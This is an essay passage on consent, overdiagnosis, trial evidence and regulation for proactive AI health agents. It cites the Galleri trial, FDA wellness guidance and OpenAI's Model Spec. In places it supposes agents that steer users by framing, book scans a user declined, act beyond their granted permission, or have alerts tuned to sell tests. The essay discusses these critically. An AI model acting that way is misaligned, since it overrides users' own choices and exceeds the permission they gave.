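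The third view leaves the decision to a trusted adviser, such as a family doctor who knows that one patient wants every result and another can't sleep after a blood test. Doctors used to claim much of this discretion. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey in 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. The earlier doctors presumably meant well, so the reversal is a reason to distrust confident guesses about what patients can bear, even well-meant ones.

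An agent has a weaker claim to such trust than a doctor, who can watch a patient's face and stop, and who has to answer for a bad decision. Jialin Liu and Siru Liu (2026) warn in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* that users may take a chatbot's warm tone as a sign of professional accountability or legal confidentiality that doesn't exist. It seems better to let users choose what they want to hear about and let the agent decide only when and how to say it.

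### The dispute over unrequested genetic findings

Medical geneticists have already argued about whether to look without asking. Exome and genome sequencing read most or all of a person's genes at once, usually to explain an illness the person already has. In March 2013, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories also search 56 other genes, linked to conditions such as inherited cancers and heart disorders, in every patient they sequenced, including children, whatever the patient or parents wanted. A child sequenced because of a developmental disorder would also be checked for gene variants that cause breast cancer in adults.

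The College gave several reasons. Doctors have a duty to warn patients of preventable harm, and a radiologist who notices a lump on an X-ray taken for another purpose reports it without asking. Proper counselling about dozens of unrelated diseases would take too long and might overwhelm people. Masking different genes for different patients would be cumbersome for laboratories. Patients who objected could still refuse sequencing.

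Critics found the last argument the weakest. A patient who refuses sequencing may lose the best chance of explaining their own illness, so they have to accept a search they may not want to get a test they need. The comparison with the radiologist is also weak. A radiologist notices what is already in the image, whereas the College wanted laboratories to search for further findings in people who had come for a diagnosis, which would be called screening if it were done with other tests.

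The College also admitted that it didn't have enough evidence to fully support its advice, and that its members' experience came largely from patients with symptoms or a family history. A variant that usually causes disease in affected families may do so less often in people with no symptoms or family history.

Children raised a further problem because earlier guidance had advised against testing them for diseases that begin in adulthood, so that they could decide for themselves later. The College replied that a child's result might be a parent's only warning of the same risk. Later in 2013, it responded to its critics in *Incidental Findings in Clinical Genomics*, maintaining that finding some of these conditions before symptoms could prevent illness and death. In 2014 it changed its position on consent and advised that patients should be able to opt out of the extra analysis. It kept the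 list of genes, which has since grown to more than 80.

The objection to tying the two together applies to health agents. Someone who wants help with her running shouldn't have to accept a search for lung disease to get it. Developers also have less excuse than the laboratories did, because software can easily switch off one analysis for one user.

The College's duty to warn is harder to apply to an agent. The College chose variants that it thought had a high chance of causing disease, and it relied on a doctor to explain each one in person. A raised heart rate is far weaker evidence, and an agent delivers the news by itself. The duty would fully apply only if the agent found comparably strong evidence, such as an old scan report recommending a follow-up that nobody arranged.

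### What happens when people learn about overdiagnosis

Letting people choose is of little use if they don't understand the choice. Researchers usually count a screening choice as informed if the person knows enough about the test and intends to act in line with their attitude to it. Hersch, Barratt and colleagues (2015), in *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection*, randomly gave 879 Australian women aged 48 to 50 one of two booklets about mammography. Both booklets covered deaths prevented and false positives, but only one explained overdiagnosis. The first five rows below come from interviews held about three weeks later. The last row comes from a follow-up paper, *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening*.

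| Outcome | With overdiagnosis explained | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Made an informed choice | 24% | 15% |
| Made an informed choice, if knowing the numbers isn't required | 50% | 19% |
| Had adequate knowledge overall | 29% | 17% |
| Felt positive about screening | 69% | 83% |
| Intended to be screened | 74% | 87% |
| Had been screened after two years | 55.1% | 56.0% |

Reading about overdiagnosis changed what women thought and planned, but the trial did not detect a change in what they did. Women's plans poorly predicted their behaviour in both groups. Among those who hadn't read about overdiagnosis, 87% intended to have a mammogram but only 56% had one. The programme's invitations or a doctor's advice may have influenced women more than a booklet they had read many months before. After two years, the women who had read about overdiagnosis still understood screening better, with 34% showing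 an adequate grasp of the main ideas, compared with 20% of the other group.

An Italian trial, *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, had a similar result in women receiving their first invitation. Informed choice rose from 36.9% with a standard brochure to 43.9% with an interactive guide, while attendance was almost the same, at 83% and 84%. Fewer than half of the 2,119 women completed the study, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested. In France, a large trial of women aged 50 to 74 found that a decision aid reduced attendance (Bourmaud, Soler-Michel and colleagues, 2016, *Decision aid on breast cancer screening reduces attendance rate*).

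Pooled results don't settle whether decision aids raise or lower uptake. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, found that decision aids clearly improved knowledge but had no significant effect on uptake. If half of a group would normally attend, its estimate implies that about 47% would attend with a decision aid, with an uncertainty range of 40% to 53%.

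A fall in screening attendance isn't necessarily a bad result. HealthDay's *Some Women in Their 40s Prefer to Delay Breast Cancer Screening* (2024) reports a survey of American women aged 39 to 49 in which the share who preferred to wait rose from 27.0% to 38.5% after they used a decision aid. Waiting is a reasonable preference, because breast cancer is less common at that age and screening prevents fewer deaths. *Randomized Trial of Information for Older Women* found that women aged 70 to 74 were also less keen to continue screening after learning why the invitations stop. If an agent were judged by how many users complete a test, these decisions to wait or stop would count as failures.

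More worryingly, three-quarters of the people who read Hersch's booklet did not make an informed choice by the strict measure, even though the booklet covered only one well-studied test. A 40-word notification is unlikely to do better, but an agent could explain the same information over several conversations and check what the user has understood.

### Wording, defaults and reminders

A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option, without forbidding the others. Wording alone can do this. The European prostate trial's result sounds much more impressive as a 13% cut in prostate cancer deaths than as about two fewer deaths per thousand men, though both are true. In a New Zealand survey published in 1998, about 80% of people said they would probably accept a cancer test when they read the relative reduction in deaths, but just over half did when they read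 the absolute reduction for the same test.

Defaults can have even stronger effects. In an American trial published in 2018, patients overdue for bowel screening either had to reply to a letter to get a home stool test or were sent the test unless they declined it. About 10% of those who had to reply completed the test, compared with 29% of those who were sent it by default. Reminders tend to have smaller effects. When a London breast screening service texted women before their first appointment, attendance rose from about 59% to 64%.

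Screening programmes have reasons to use these methods. *Investigating informed choice in screening programmes* explains that programmes aim for high uptake to improve the population's health and to justify their cost, but that too much emphasis on uptake can leave people without support in making a choice. Defenders of nudging add that someone has to pick a default, and that many people who miss a test had intended to take it but forgot.

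The opposing view is that people need information and time to reflect, "free from steering or nudging," as *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* puts it. According to that review, many official programmes use framing to raise participation and mention overdiagnosis vaguely or not at all. Researchers who sat in on German gynaecologists' consultations found that none of the doctors mentioned overdiagnosis, even when women asked about the harms of mammograms. About one in five decision aids for cancer screening omits it.

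Each side has a point about a different kind of nudge. A text message reminding a woman of a mammogram she has decided to have helps her carry out her own decision. An agent that tells her the benefit as a large percentage and leaves out overdiagnosis makes the decision for her, and if the mammogram finds a harmless cancer, she will be harmed by a choice she didn't really make. Sending a stool test by default falls between these. It seems acceptable when trials support the test and the person can throw the kit away. Pre-booking a chest scan for the 45-year-old runner would use the same psychology to steer her toward a test that probably does people like her more harm than good.

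An agent could also talk people out of useful screening by opening with the most frightening story of overtreatment. A fair message gives benefits and harms for the same number of people over the same period, and makes "no" as easy to press as "yes". After a refusal, the agent should not raise the subject again unless something relevant has changed.

An agent can be much more persuasive than a letter because it has information about the runner's parent and can detect from her heart rate when she is tense. Outsiders can read a public leaflet and complain if it leaves out the harms, but only the user sees an agent's message, and the next user may get a different one. Bias could therefore go unnoticed unless the developer lets independent reviewers examine large samples of messages.

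### Can someone consent to a finding they can't foresee?

Standing consent is permission given once, in advance, for a kind of monitoring or message. An agent that checks data every day can't easily work without it. But a person who agrees today doesn't know what the agent will find, and in a few years the agent may detect diseases that no smartwatch can detect now.

People can agree to something without knowing everything it will involve. A patient who consents to an operation lets the surgeon deal with bleeding that neither of them expected. The patient can understand the kinds of consequences in advance, and the same could be true when an agent looks for disease. The runner doesn't need a list of 200 diseases to understand that she might learn of an incurable illness, or that an unclear result might lead to a biopsy. Her agreement is meaningful if she has thought about those possibilities,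 but it means very little if she just tapped "continue" to reach her running statistics.

Blanket consent, one switch for everything, is convenient and makes sure that nobody misses an urgent warning because of a forgotten setting. It has the fault of the College's first policy, since a user who wants one function has to accept them all. Liu and Liu propose dividing health data into four tiers of sensitivity. In their scheme, consent at sign-up would cover general health questions, while the most sensitive data would need explicit permission that lapses unless the user renews it. They designed these tiers for storing and sharing data, but developers could adapt the idea to findings, with settings like these:

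| Kind of finding | Example | Suggested starting setting |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency under way | Breathing has nearly stopped | On |
| A service that good trials support | An overdue bowel test | On, until the user declines |
| A treatable condition, with unclear benefit from finding it early | Brief atrial fibrillation in a healthy 45-year-old | Off, until the user has read about the harms |
| A disease whose course treatment can't change | Early signs of Huntington's disease in movement data | Off, until the user asks for it |

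Letting users choose by category takes only a few questions, but categories are too broad to capture every preference. Someone might want to know about their risk of blindness but not of dementia. Treatments also improve, so a disease can move up the table, and the agent should tell the user when that happens.

Asking permission before each search can reveal what the agent suspects, even though it might seem the most respectful option. If an agent asks, "May I check your walking for signs of Parkinson's disease?", the user will wonder what prompted it. Suppose the agent first runs a quiet check like the one at the start of this article, on 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease. The check flags 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. The agent then asks the people it flagged for permission to tell them the result. It could hide who was flagged by also asking people it hasn't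 flagged.

| Who gets the question | People asked | Chance of disease for someone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Only people the check flagged | 585 | 15% |
| Those people and a tenth of the rest | about 1,530 | 6% |
| Those people and half of the rest | about 5,290 | 1.8% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1% |

The agent can remove the hint completely only by asking everyone, and the partial disguises depend on worrying hundreds or thousands of people for no medical reason. It has also already searched by the time it asks, so a user who didn't want the search cannot refuse it.

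The agent can avoid both problems by asking at times unrelated to the user's data. It could ask every user the same question at sign-up, once a year, and whenever an update lets it detect something new. Asking more often also has a drawback, because people who see many permission requests learn to approve them without reading them.

### Changed minds, failing memory and relatives

Consent given at 45 may not suit the same person at 60. Someone who didn't want to know about dementia may change their mind when a friend falls ill, and the agent should make it easy to change that choice. A user who hasn't heard a finding can still ask for it, perhaps too late to benefit, but one who has heard it can't unlearn it. This is a reason to keep sensitive categories off at first, though a weak one where delay could be fatal.

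Some people may want an agent to delay acting on certain future requests. A man who knows that he panics about his heart could tell the agent, during a calm week, to wait until morning if he asks for scans at night. This instruction could be useful because many language models comply when a patient keeps insisting. The delay is easier to justify than one the agent imposed by itself, because he consented to it. It should still be short, and it shouldn't apply to new symptoms such as crushing chest pain.

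Cognitive decline is harder, because the finding may cast doubt on the person's ability to consent. An agent might notice slower typing, missed medicines and repeated questions. If it tells the user, he may not understand or remember. If it tells his daughter, it breaks his confidence based on what is really a screening test, and many people who type more slowly are only tired or have arthritis. The USPSTF considers the evidence on screening older adults for cognitive impairment insufficient. It is best to settle this while the user is well. He could name someone for the agent to contact, say what should prompt the contact, and ask for a doctor's assessment before anyone takes over his decisions.

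Relatives can have their own interest in a person's health information. If the runner's records show an inherited cancer risk, her sister has perhaps a one in two chance of sharing it and may not know. In a similar case, decided by an English court in 2020, a man with Huntington's disease had refused to let his doctors tell his pregnant daughter about the diagnosis. She later learned that she had inherited the disease, and sued. The judge held that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his confidentiality, but that they had not been wrong to keep his secret.

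The agent should explain to the runner why the result matters to her family and offer to help her write to them. It should not warn her sister directly, although a company whose agent serves both sisters holds the records to do so. Even a vague message suggesting a genetic test might reveal that the runner's result prompted it, and the sister may not want to know. If the runner refuses to tell her family, a doctor or genetic counsellor should handle the disagreement, since they can hear her reasons and are answerable for what they decide.

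### What OpenAI's rules settle and leave open

OpenAI publishes general rules for how its models should treat users, which it describes as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow these rules (*Model Spec*, 2025).

Under the rules, a model should consider how to help users reach their long-term goals, but must never pursue on its own a goal that the user's instructions don't state or logically require. For example, it may offer advice about a quarrel with a colleague, but must not message the colleague. It may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but must respect the final decision. That rules out hard paternalism that presses tests on users, such as booking one the user has declined. A model also must not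 pursue revenue for OpenAI, which matters if the company ever earns money from the tests its assistant suggests.

Under the rules, for tasks that involve actions, the model and the user must share a clear understanding of what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. The model must stay within those limits even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's best interest. Every permission must expire after a set time, so a health agent would need the user to renew standing consent periodically. The limits also should not be so narrow that users confirm everything out of habit.

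The runner linked her watch to track her running, so a search for lung disease seems to fall outside the agreement. Under the rules, a model that would do much better with wider permission should notify the user and ask for it. This works well for a travel booking, where asking for a bigger budget does no harm. In medicine, the agent may have to reveal what it has noticed to explain why it is asking, before she has agreed to hear it.

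It is also unclear how much a user has to agree to. The rules let a product's design define the permission, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that the user's agreement can be "explicit or implicit". A user who turns on "proactive updates" might therefore be agreeing to a reminder about a blood test, a warning about cancer, or both. When instructions are ambiguous, a model should assume that the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want. But there may be no average preference worth assuming, because people differ enormously in how many false alarms they would accept to save one life, and some don't want certain news at all.

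OpenAI also wants people to have easy access to reliable safety-critical information, which could conflict with a user's wish not to know about a curable disease. When its highest-level rules conflict, the Model Spec tells the model to do nothing. This is sensible for software that might delete files, since the user can delete them later. But a health agent that does nothing stays silent, and a user with a treatable cancer could die as a result.

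OpenAI has revised the rules since, most recently in August 2026. The release notes list changes on teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's limits, but none to the rules on agreed permission. The wellbeing guidance it added in October 2025 covers mental distress and emotional reliance on the assistant, not screening. For health data, OpenAI could close much of the gap by listing the kinds of finding that "proactive updates" include and letting users turn each kind on or off separately.

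## How could an agent be shown to do more good than harm, and do the rules require it?

An agent can respect every wish its users express and still leave them worse off on average. To find out whether it does, a developer has to compare outcomes for the agent's users with outcomes for similar people who don't have it. The easiest figures to collect don't provide that comparison.

### Why finding more disease proves little

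The eager agent described earlier would have looked better by number of confirmed diagnoses and by user ratings, even though nearly all the extra cancers it found were harmless. Stage at diagnosis seems a more convincing measure, because people diagnosed at an early stage usually live longer. Doctors grade most cancers from stage I, when the cancer is small and confined to where it began, to stage IV, when it has spread to distant organs.

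A company can report earlier diagnosis without having helped anyone. Suppose doctors in a town find 100 early-stage and 100 late-stage cancers a year, and a new test finds another 100 early-stage cancers that are harmless. The share found early rises from 50% to 67%, but there are still 100 late-stage cancers. A fair comparison is therefore based on the number of late-stage cases per 1,000 people offered the test.

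Even a real fall in late-stage cases may not save lives. A British trial randomly assigned about 200,000 women to ovarian cancer screening or no screening. Those who had yearly blood tests developed 10% fewer stage III and IV cancers than unscreened women, but after about 16 years, screening had not reduced deaths from the disease.

Late-stage cancer is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Researchers pooled earlier screening trials and compared it with deaths for five types of cancer. One of them explains in The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* that nobody knows how the two relate for many of the other cancers that newer blood tests detect. GRAIL, which makes one of these tests, objects that the analysis relied on screening for single cancers.

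*Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* simulated a trial like GRAIL's and predicted 6% to 23% fewer late-stage cancers over three years but only 6% to 9% fewer cancer deaths over five.

### What the NHS-Galleri trial found

GRAIL's Galleri test checks DNA fragments in the blood for chemical marks that suggest cancer, and predicts where in the body the cancer began. NHS-Galleri was the first randomised trial of such a test to report results. About 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England gave blood three times over two years. All had the usual screening, and half also had their blood tested with Galleri. GRAIL paid for the trial, and an independent academic group ran it.

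Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, writes that the researchers expected 20% fewer stage III and IV diagnoses across the 12 types of cancer they had chosen in advance for the main comparison. The table combines that account with figures from LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) and The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*.

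| Outcome | Result with the test |
|---|---|
| Stage III and IV cancers, 12 types (main endpoint) | 3% more, with a range from 8% fewer to 14% more |
| Stage IV cancers | 14% fewer, which could be chance |
| Stage I to III cancers | 19% more |
| Cancers found by any screening | 1,173, against 290 without the test |
| Cancers found in other ways | 2,464, against 3,110 |
| All cancers | 3,637, against 3,400 |

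Screening found four times as many cancers in the group that had the test, but the main endpoint did not improve. Of the 883 extra cancers that screening found, about 646 would have been found in other ways during the trial. The other 237 might have appeared later or not at all.

The trial's leaders emphasise the fall in stage IV disease. In University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers*, Charles Swanton, one of its two chief investigators, calls the fall "clinically meaningful" because doctors can more often try to cure a cancer before it reaches stage IV. CLP's *Galleri Multi-Cancer Blood Test Reduces Stage IV Diagnoses* reports falls of 22% in the second round and 26% in the third.

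Swanton has a point, because the main endpoint could miss a benefit. If the test finds a cancer at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV, the combined count of stage III and IV cancers stays the same, though the patient may do better. If half of the late-stage cancers in the control group were stage IV, the published ratios imply that stage III diagnoses rose by about 20%.

The figures for later rounds probably overstate the test's benefit, however. Suppose a stage IV cancer would cause symptoms in month 14. In the tested group, doctors may find it in month 1 and count it in the first round, while in the control group they would find it in the second. The second round then looks better for the tested group even if nobody's cancer was found at an earlier stage. This problem affects the 14% fall over the whole trial less, but that fall wasn't statistically significant.

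According to Ground News' *NHS trial of blood test offers 'genuine hope'*, Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London said the researchers presented their findings "far more positively than the overall results justify." Levin-Scherz quotes a New England Journal of Medicine editorial that gave an "unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening.

About 52% of people who tested positive had cancer, compared with 15% in the example at the start of this article, and the tested group had 20% fewer cancers diagnosed in emergencies. But the trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths, and its researchers are still following the participants. For now, the results are a stronger reason to run further trials than to offer the test to everyone over 50.

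### A fair trial of a health agent

A trial could randomly assign volunteers to an agent that sends unprompted health messages or to the same app with those messages switched off. Random assignment matters because people who turn on health alerts may already be more worried, or more careful, than those who don't. The researchers should also compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who later mute the agent, because excluding them might leave out the people it upset most.

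The researchers would need hospital and insurance records as well as data from the app, because a message about the runner's heart rate could lead to a thyroid operation at a hospital whose staff don't know about the agent.

| What to measure | Source | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits, scans and biopsies | Medical and insurance records | Months |
| Anxiety and lost sleep | The same questionnaire for both groups | Months, then yearly |
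| Harm from tests and treatment | Hospital records and patients' own reports | One to five years |
| Late-stage disease per 1,000 people | Disease registries | Three years or more |
| Deaths, and extra diagnoses that never even out | Death and disease registries | Ten years or more |

Patients' own reports matter because hospital records often omit problems such as incontinence, a gap that also affected the prostate screening trials.

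The number of people needed depends on how rare the outcome is and how much the agent changes it. A trial with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Suppose 0.5% of the control group die of the diseases the agent looks for, and the agent would cut that to 0.4%. With the usual 5% limit on false positive findings, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 70{,}000$$

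where $p_1$ is 0.005 and $p_2$ is 0.004. The same formula gives the other rows below.

| What the trial has to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Deaths fall from 0.5% to 0.4% | 70,000 |
| Half the users ignore the agent, so deaths fall only to 0.45% | 300,000 |
| Users are younger, and deaths fall from 0.05% to 0.04% | 700,000 |
| Late-stage disease falls from 1.5% to 1.2% | 23,000 |
| The share who have a follow-up scan rises from 10% to 12% | 3,800 |

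A small trial can show within months that an agent leads to more scans, but showing that those scans save lives would take a huge one. A company with tens of millions of users could recruit enough people more easily than most universities. Tracking those people through hospital and death records for ten years would be harder, especially in countries without national registers.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

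Developers may replace an agent's language model several times a year, so a ten-year trial could end with a result about software that is no longer in use. A partial solution is to test the rules that decide when the agent sends an alert and what it recommends. The developer could then keep those rules fixed and replace only the model that writes the messages. If a new model changes who gets an alert, the old result may no longer apply.

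A staggered roll-out produces results faster. The company randomly chooses which users get a feature first and compares them with those still waiting. This adds little cost if the company already planned to release the feature gradually. A year is long enough to count scans, biopsies and anxious users, but too short to measure deaths. Measuring deaths would require leaving a randomly chosen group without the feature for many years.

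Assigning the agent to whole regions instead of individual users would also show whether it harms people who don't use it. If its alerts lengthen the queue for scans, everyone nearby waits longer, including the control group, so a trial that randomises individuals could miss the effect. The study of waiting times in England's Galleri regions found only modest delays, according to epocrates, but recommends monitoring for such effects when screening reaches whole populations.

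In a withheld-alert comparison, the agent analyses everyone's data, and the researchers randomly choose which of the people it flags receive the alert. Suppose the agent flags 5% of users, and alerts cut deaths among them from 4% to 2%. Across all users, deaths fall by the same 0.1 percentage points as before. But the trial needs only about 1,140 flagged people per arm, and roughly 45,000 users would be enough to fill both arms.

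Under this design, some people won't be told about a warning sign. That is defensible if nobody knows whether the alert helps, the participants have agreed to it, and emergencies are exempt. It might be acceptable to withhold an alert about brief atrial fibrillation in a healthy 45-year-old, but not one about an old report recommending a scan that nobody arranged. The design also can't show whether people who hear nothing become falsely reassured and ignore symptoms.

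Developers can also test each new version on old data from people known to have stayed healthy for years afterwards. If a version sends no needless alerts in 3,000 person-years of data, its true rate of needless alerts is probably below one per 1,000 person-years. The data should include people who fell ill too, or a version that never sends an alert would get a perfect score. Such a test can catch, before release, a version that would alarm too many people, but it can't measure how people would respond to an alert.

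### What regulators require

In the United States, an agent sold for general wellness can reach the public without any of these studies. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance revised in January, covers low-risk products intended only for wellness. The agency does not intend to check whether these products meet the requirements for medical devices, including review before sale and injury reports afterwards.

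FDA staff said in a briefing for manufacturers that alerts from these products may tell users that a reading is high or low and that seeing a health professional may help. The alerts should not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. The staff's example begins, "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days," and suggests checking with a doctor if that is unexpected.

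Under this guidance, a wellness product could tell the runner about her heart rate but could not recommend a chest scan. That limit would spare her the worst of the cascade described earlier. But the product also couldn't tell her that her chance of lung cancer is only about 1 in 1,000, because that would name a disease. A vague message that sends her to a doctor may worry her more than a specific one that explains how weak the evidence is.

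The FDA's guidance says makers should validate measurements that resemble those used in clinics, but it doesn't specify how. Makers can do their own tests, and the FDA encourages them to publish the results. These tests show whether a watch measures blood pressure correctly, but not whether people benefit from being told their reading. The law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) points out that makers have to validate such values but aren't allowed to claim clinical accuracy, so they may struggle to tell customers how good their products are.

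GAO found in August that makers of wellness devices don't have to disclose how they test performance or what they find. The FDA also doesn't enforce any requirement to monitor these devices after sale. Medical associations told GAO that a decline in an AI model's accuracy could go unnoticed for long periods and affect many patients.

Oversight of medical devices is stricter but also limited. In 2026, after reports of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, a company recalled glucose sensors that gave falsely low readings. Device makers must report such injuries. But in July 2025, FDA officials told GAO that they had no plans to include digital health technologies in the FDA's system for actively monitoring products on the market.

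The US health secretary hopes all Americans will wear a health device. If all 340 million or so did, a feature that wrongly alerted 1% of healthy wearers a year would send false alerts to more than three million people.

Even the stricter route doesn't necessarily require proof that a test saves lives. In September, an FDA advisory panel voted on Galleri, which is already on sale in the United States without approval. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) reports that the panel voted 10–0 that the test is safe, 6–4 that it is effective, and 7–2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks. The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026) reports that the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision, and that the panel wanted claims of "early" detection removed. The FDA doesn't have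 to follow the panel's advice.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties such as risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. EU medical device law still applies in the meantime, but whether it covers a product also depends on the purpose the maker states, so an agent sold for wellness may fall outside it.

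To close this gap, Liu and Liu propose regulating health assistants by what they can do. An agent that assesses symptoms or gives advice on treatment would need certification even if its maker called it a wellness product. They acknowledge that their ideas for enforcing this still need testing.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying out AI that makes some medical decisions. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived those requirements and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The first pilot, announced in January with the company Doctronic, lets AI renew existing prescriptions. GAO notes that the pilot agreements don't remove the legal rights of anyone harmed by the technology.

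In October, Utah approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One of them, from Nolla Health, lets AI write first prescriptions for acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The new pilots will also have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

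Starting small and loosening oversight in stages limits the damage from an obvious fault but is less likely to catch a rare one. If doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. After 500 prescriptions without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%.

This kind of review would also work less well for an agent that looks for disease in healthy people. Acne patients have asked for treatment and can see within weeks whether it works. A doctor who reviews 500 suggested scans may find each one reasonable, as the Korean doctors who scanned healthy thyroids presumably did. A pilot of a screening agent would need a control group and evaluators who track what happens to people after the scan.

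### Who gains from an alert

A company that sells both the alert and the follow-up test earns as much from a false alarm as from a correct one. In the example at the start of this article, the agent flagged 585 people, of whom 495 were healthy. If all 585 bought a $500 scan from the agent's maker, about 85% of the $292,500 in sales would come from healthy people. Lowering the specificity from 95% to 90% would bring in another $247,500 without finding any more cases.

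Some companies already sell both monitoring and tests. Function Health sells blood tests and owns the MRI company Ezra, and the wearable makers Oura and Whoop began offering blood test panels in 2025. This doesn't show that they set their alerts to sell more tests, but outsiders can't rule that out unless the companies publish how often they send alerts and what users buy afterwards. Boxall calls AI wellness features a "subtle scare tactic" for selling new devices and upgrades.

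Fear of lawsuits encourages alerts, just as it keeps cascades going. Someone whose cancer was missed could use the agent's log to show that it detected a change and didn't alert them, but a patient would have almost no way to prove that a cancer was overdiagnosed.

The safest legal choice may be not to look for disease at all. One manufacturer told GAO that a wearable that estimates the risk of falls from how a person walks isn't on sale because clinicians fear being held responsible for acting on its alerts. Fear of lawsuits could keep a useful product off the market while making existing ones too quick to raise an alarm.

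Liu and Liu suggest limited legal protection for companies that pass independent checks and monitor their products after release, along with compensation for people who are harmed. This protection could help with overdiagnosis if it covered an agent that stayed silent under a published threshold, but it would do little good if it covered silence only when the company had followed an outdated or careless rule.

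Insurers have the opposite incentive. They pay for a scan or colonoscopy now, while the savings from preventing a cancer may come ten years later, after the customer has moved to another insurer. An agent run by an insurer might therefore say too little even about tests that clearly save lives. But insurers also have good reason not to pay for unproven tests. Levin-Scherz expects employers who offer Galleri to spend more on care overall, without good evidence that it benefits their workforce as a whole.

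Medicare is planning to test a system in which payment for coordinated care depends on whether patients' health improves. That care may include technology, so the payments could reward an agent that helps people control their blood pressure. The system would be less useful for cancer screening, because an insurer would have to wait years to learn whether anyone had benefited.

### The case against heavier regulation

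Waiting for proof can also lead to deaths. If an agent could prevent 100 deaths per 100,000 users over ten years, withholding it from ten million people during a ten-year trial would lead to about 10,000 preventable deaths. Nobody would know the agent's benefit in advance, but regulators should count these deaths as a possible harm of delay.

Strict rules can also protect large companies from competition. Manufacturers told GAO that they often rely on sales of wellness products to recover development costs, even when they eventually want to make medical devices. Certification could raise those costs and favour established companies. Stricter approval for medical devices might also push more manufacturers to sell their products for wellness, which requires less evidence.

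The law firm Honigman argues in *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* that the FDA's January guidance allows more flexibility in some areas without overturning the earlier policy. The changes are more modest than Marty Makary's words suggest. Makary, who announced the guidance as FDA commissioner, wanted the agency to "get out of the way," according to Chen (2026) in *FDA General Wellness Policy for Wearables*.

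Personal freedom is another argument against strict rules. Adults can buy a blood pressure cuff, search for their symptoms online or ask a general chatbot about their watch data without anyone's permission. Strict rules for specialised health agents might lead people to use general chatbots that developers have tested less carefully for this purpose.

These arguments are strong for an agent that suggests a cuff reading or reminds someone about an overdue bowel test. They are weaker for one that sends healthy people for scans, because its users can't judge the risk of overdiagnosis from their own experience and because other patients may have to wait longer. Regulators could ask for more evidence as the suggested follow-up becomes more burdensome. A reminder to use a cuff might need only a published false alarm rate, while a feature that recommends chest scans would have to start in a randomised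 trial.
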